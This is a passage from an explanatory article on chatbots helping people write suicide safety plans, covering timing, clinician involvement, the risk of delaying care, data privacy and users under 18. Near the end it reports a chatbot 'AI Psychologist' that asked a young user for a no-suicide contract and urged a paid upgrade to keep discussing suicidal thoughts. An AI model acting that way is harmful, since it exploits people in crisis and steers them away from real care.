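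The advice on timing seems right for someone who may act within minutes. That person needs human help at once, and six steps of questions could use up the time. But emergency departments make plans with people soon after a crisis, when the worst has passed. A chatbot could do something similar by agreeing on one step with Nadia that night, such as texting 988, and offering the full plan the next day. It would have to judge, only from what she types, whether she is in immediate danger or past the worst.

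The advice to involve a professional has less direct support. In Lohani and colleagues' trial, people who filled in the form mostly alone did about as well as those who planned with a clinician, but a clinician still explained and reviewed the form. Nobody has compared suicide attempts between people who fill in the form with no clinician involved and people who plan with one.

### Could a plan delay human care?

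Nadia might finish the plan, feel that she has dealt with the problem and put off calling Dr. Osei. Larkin and colleagues also worry that handing patients a tablet could confirm their feelings of being disconnected and a burden, which were common among patients in their trial. They warn that programs that increase loneliness may do more harm than good.

If a chatbot's safety plan leads some users to delay professional care, whether it does more good than harm depends on how well the plan works. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 2% risk of attempting suicide over some period. Without a chatbot, 200 of them would reach a professional, and that care would halve their risk, so we would expect 18 attempts. If all 1,000 are offered a plan, 50 of the 200 might put off care because of it. If the plan lowers risk by 10% among everyone not in care, the expected number of attempts falls to about 17. If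 the plan has no effect, the number rises to 18.5. These figures are invented, but they show that an ineffective plan that delays care is harmful even if users like it.

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot should act as a bridge, like teachers, religious leaders and other community helpers who learn to recognize a crisis, calm the person and connect them with care. The chatbot would offer to make a safety plan when the user is open to it, or let the user practice a crisis line call, while being clear that trained people are more reliable. The paper reports no test of this idea. Seven of its writers worked for Microsoft, which makes a general-purpose chatbot, during at least part of the paper's preparation.

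A safety plan connects the user with other people better than most things a chatbot can offer, because half of its steps involve them. The chatbot can make that connection more definite by ending with whom the user will show the plan to and when, such as Leila on Sunday. Beyond Now lets users email the plan to a supporter or doctor, and eMHPrac's *Beyond Now* says the app should be part of wider support. Larkin and colleagues suggest that patients could start the plan with software and then go through it with a clinician, either before leaving the hospital or by telephone. This would save clinicians time and give them a chance to catch a bad entry.

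### Reassuring the company, and keeping the data

A finished plan could reassure a company just as a signed no-suicide contract once reassured clinicians. Software could easily record that a user had completed a plan, and the company might then monitor that user less closely. It should still respond to later warning signs as it would have without the plan, and it would learn more from asking Nadia whether the plan helped than from counting completed plans.

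Asking her to promise to follow the plan would also give her a reason to hide a lapse, as a no-suicide contract does. The chatbot can instead ask which entry in the plan she would try first.

A safety plan also contains unusually revealing information: when someone becomes suicidal, who knows about it, what is in their home, and the phone numbers of relatives who never agreed to share them. Donnelly and colleagues had to leave three of the seven sections out of their analysis because removing names and numbers to protect patients' privacy left too little to grade. The young adults in Meyerhoff and colleagues' study wanted to know how a planning service would store their data, whether humans would read it and when it would break confidentiality. A chatbot should explain this before asking its first question, since the user can't take back what they have typed.

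Nadia can avoid some of the risk. The chatbot can help with the fourth step if she types only "my sister", and she can add the name and number to her own copy, on paper or in her phone. She can also use that copy when the app isn't working. But if she wants the chatbot to remind her of the plan months later, the company has to keep at least part of it, and some people will reasonably decide that the reminder isn't worth the risk.

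### Users under 18

One trial with adolescents is weaker evidence for planning by chatbot than it may seem. Gorka, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, randomly assigned 51 people aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal thoughts to make a crisis response plan by chat, make one in person or write a safety plan on their own online. Two weeks later, about 40% reported no suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. Suicidal thoughts became less severe in the chat and self-guided groups but not in the in-person group.

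However, according to the registration copied by Syfrah, the "chat" was a typed conversation with a trained therapist. The self-guided group is closer to what software could offer, and its improvement is encouraging, but each group had only about 17 people and there was no comparison group without a plan. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), where the lead researcher works, reported that adolescents in the chat group were more likely to use their plans than those in the in-person group. Typing may suit teenagers whether a person or a chatbot is replying.

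The medical center also notes that many teenagers avoid care because they fear it will automatically involve their caregivers. They may stop using a chatbot that asks for a parent's number in its first message. But *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* explains that clinicians who treat suicidal young people usually encourage contact with parents or other trusted adults. A 14-year-old also has much less control than Nadia over what is kept at home, so means safety will usually require an adult to act. The chatbot could start with the teenager's own coping ideas, then ask which adult would be easiest to tell and help write the first message to that person. If the danger is at home, that adult might be a school counselor or an aunt.

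Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents and say that younger children need stricter safeguards. Some products have fallen far short of that. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* reports that an "AI Psychologist" on the chatbot app CHAI asked for a no-suicide contract and suggested paying for an upgrade to talk more about suicidal thoughts. There is little evidence that safety plans reduce suicide attempts among young people, even when clinicians make them, so a company has no good basis for letting a child write one with a chatbot without any person knowing.
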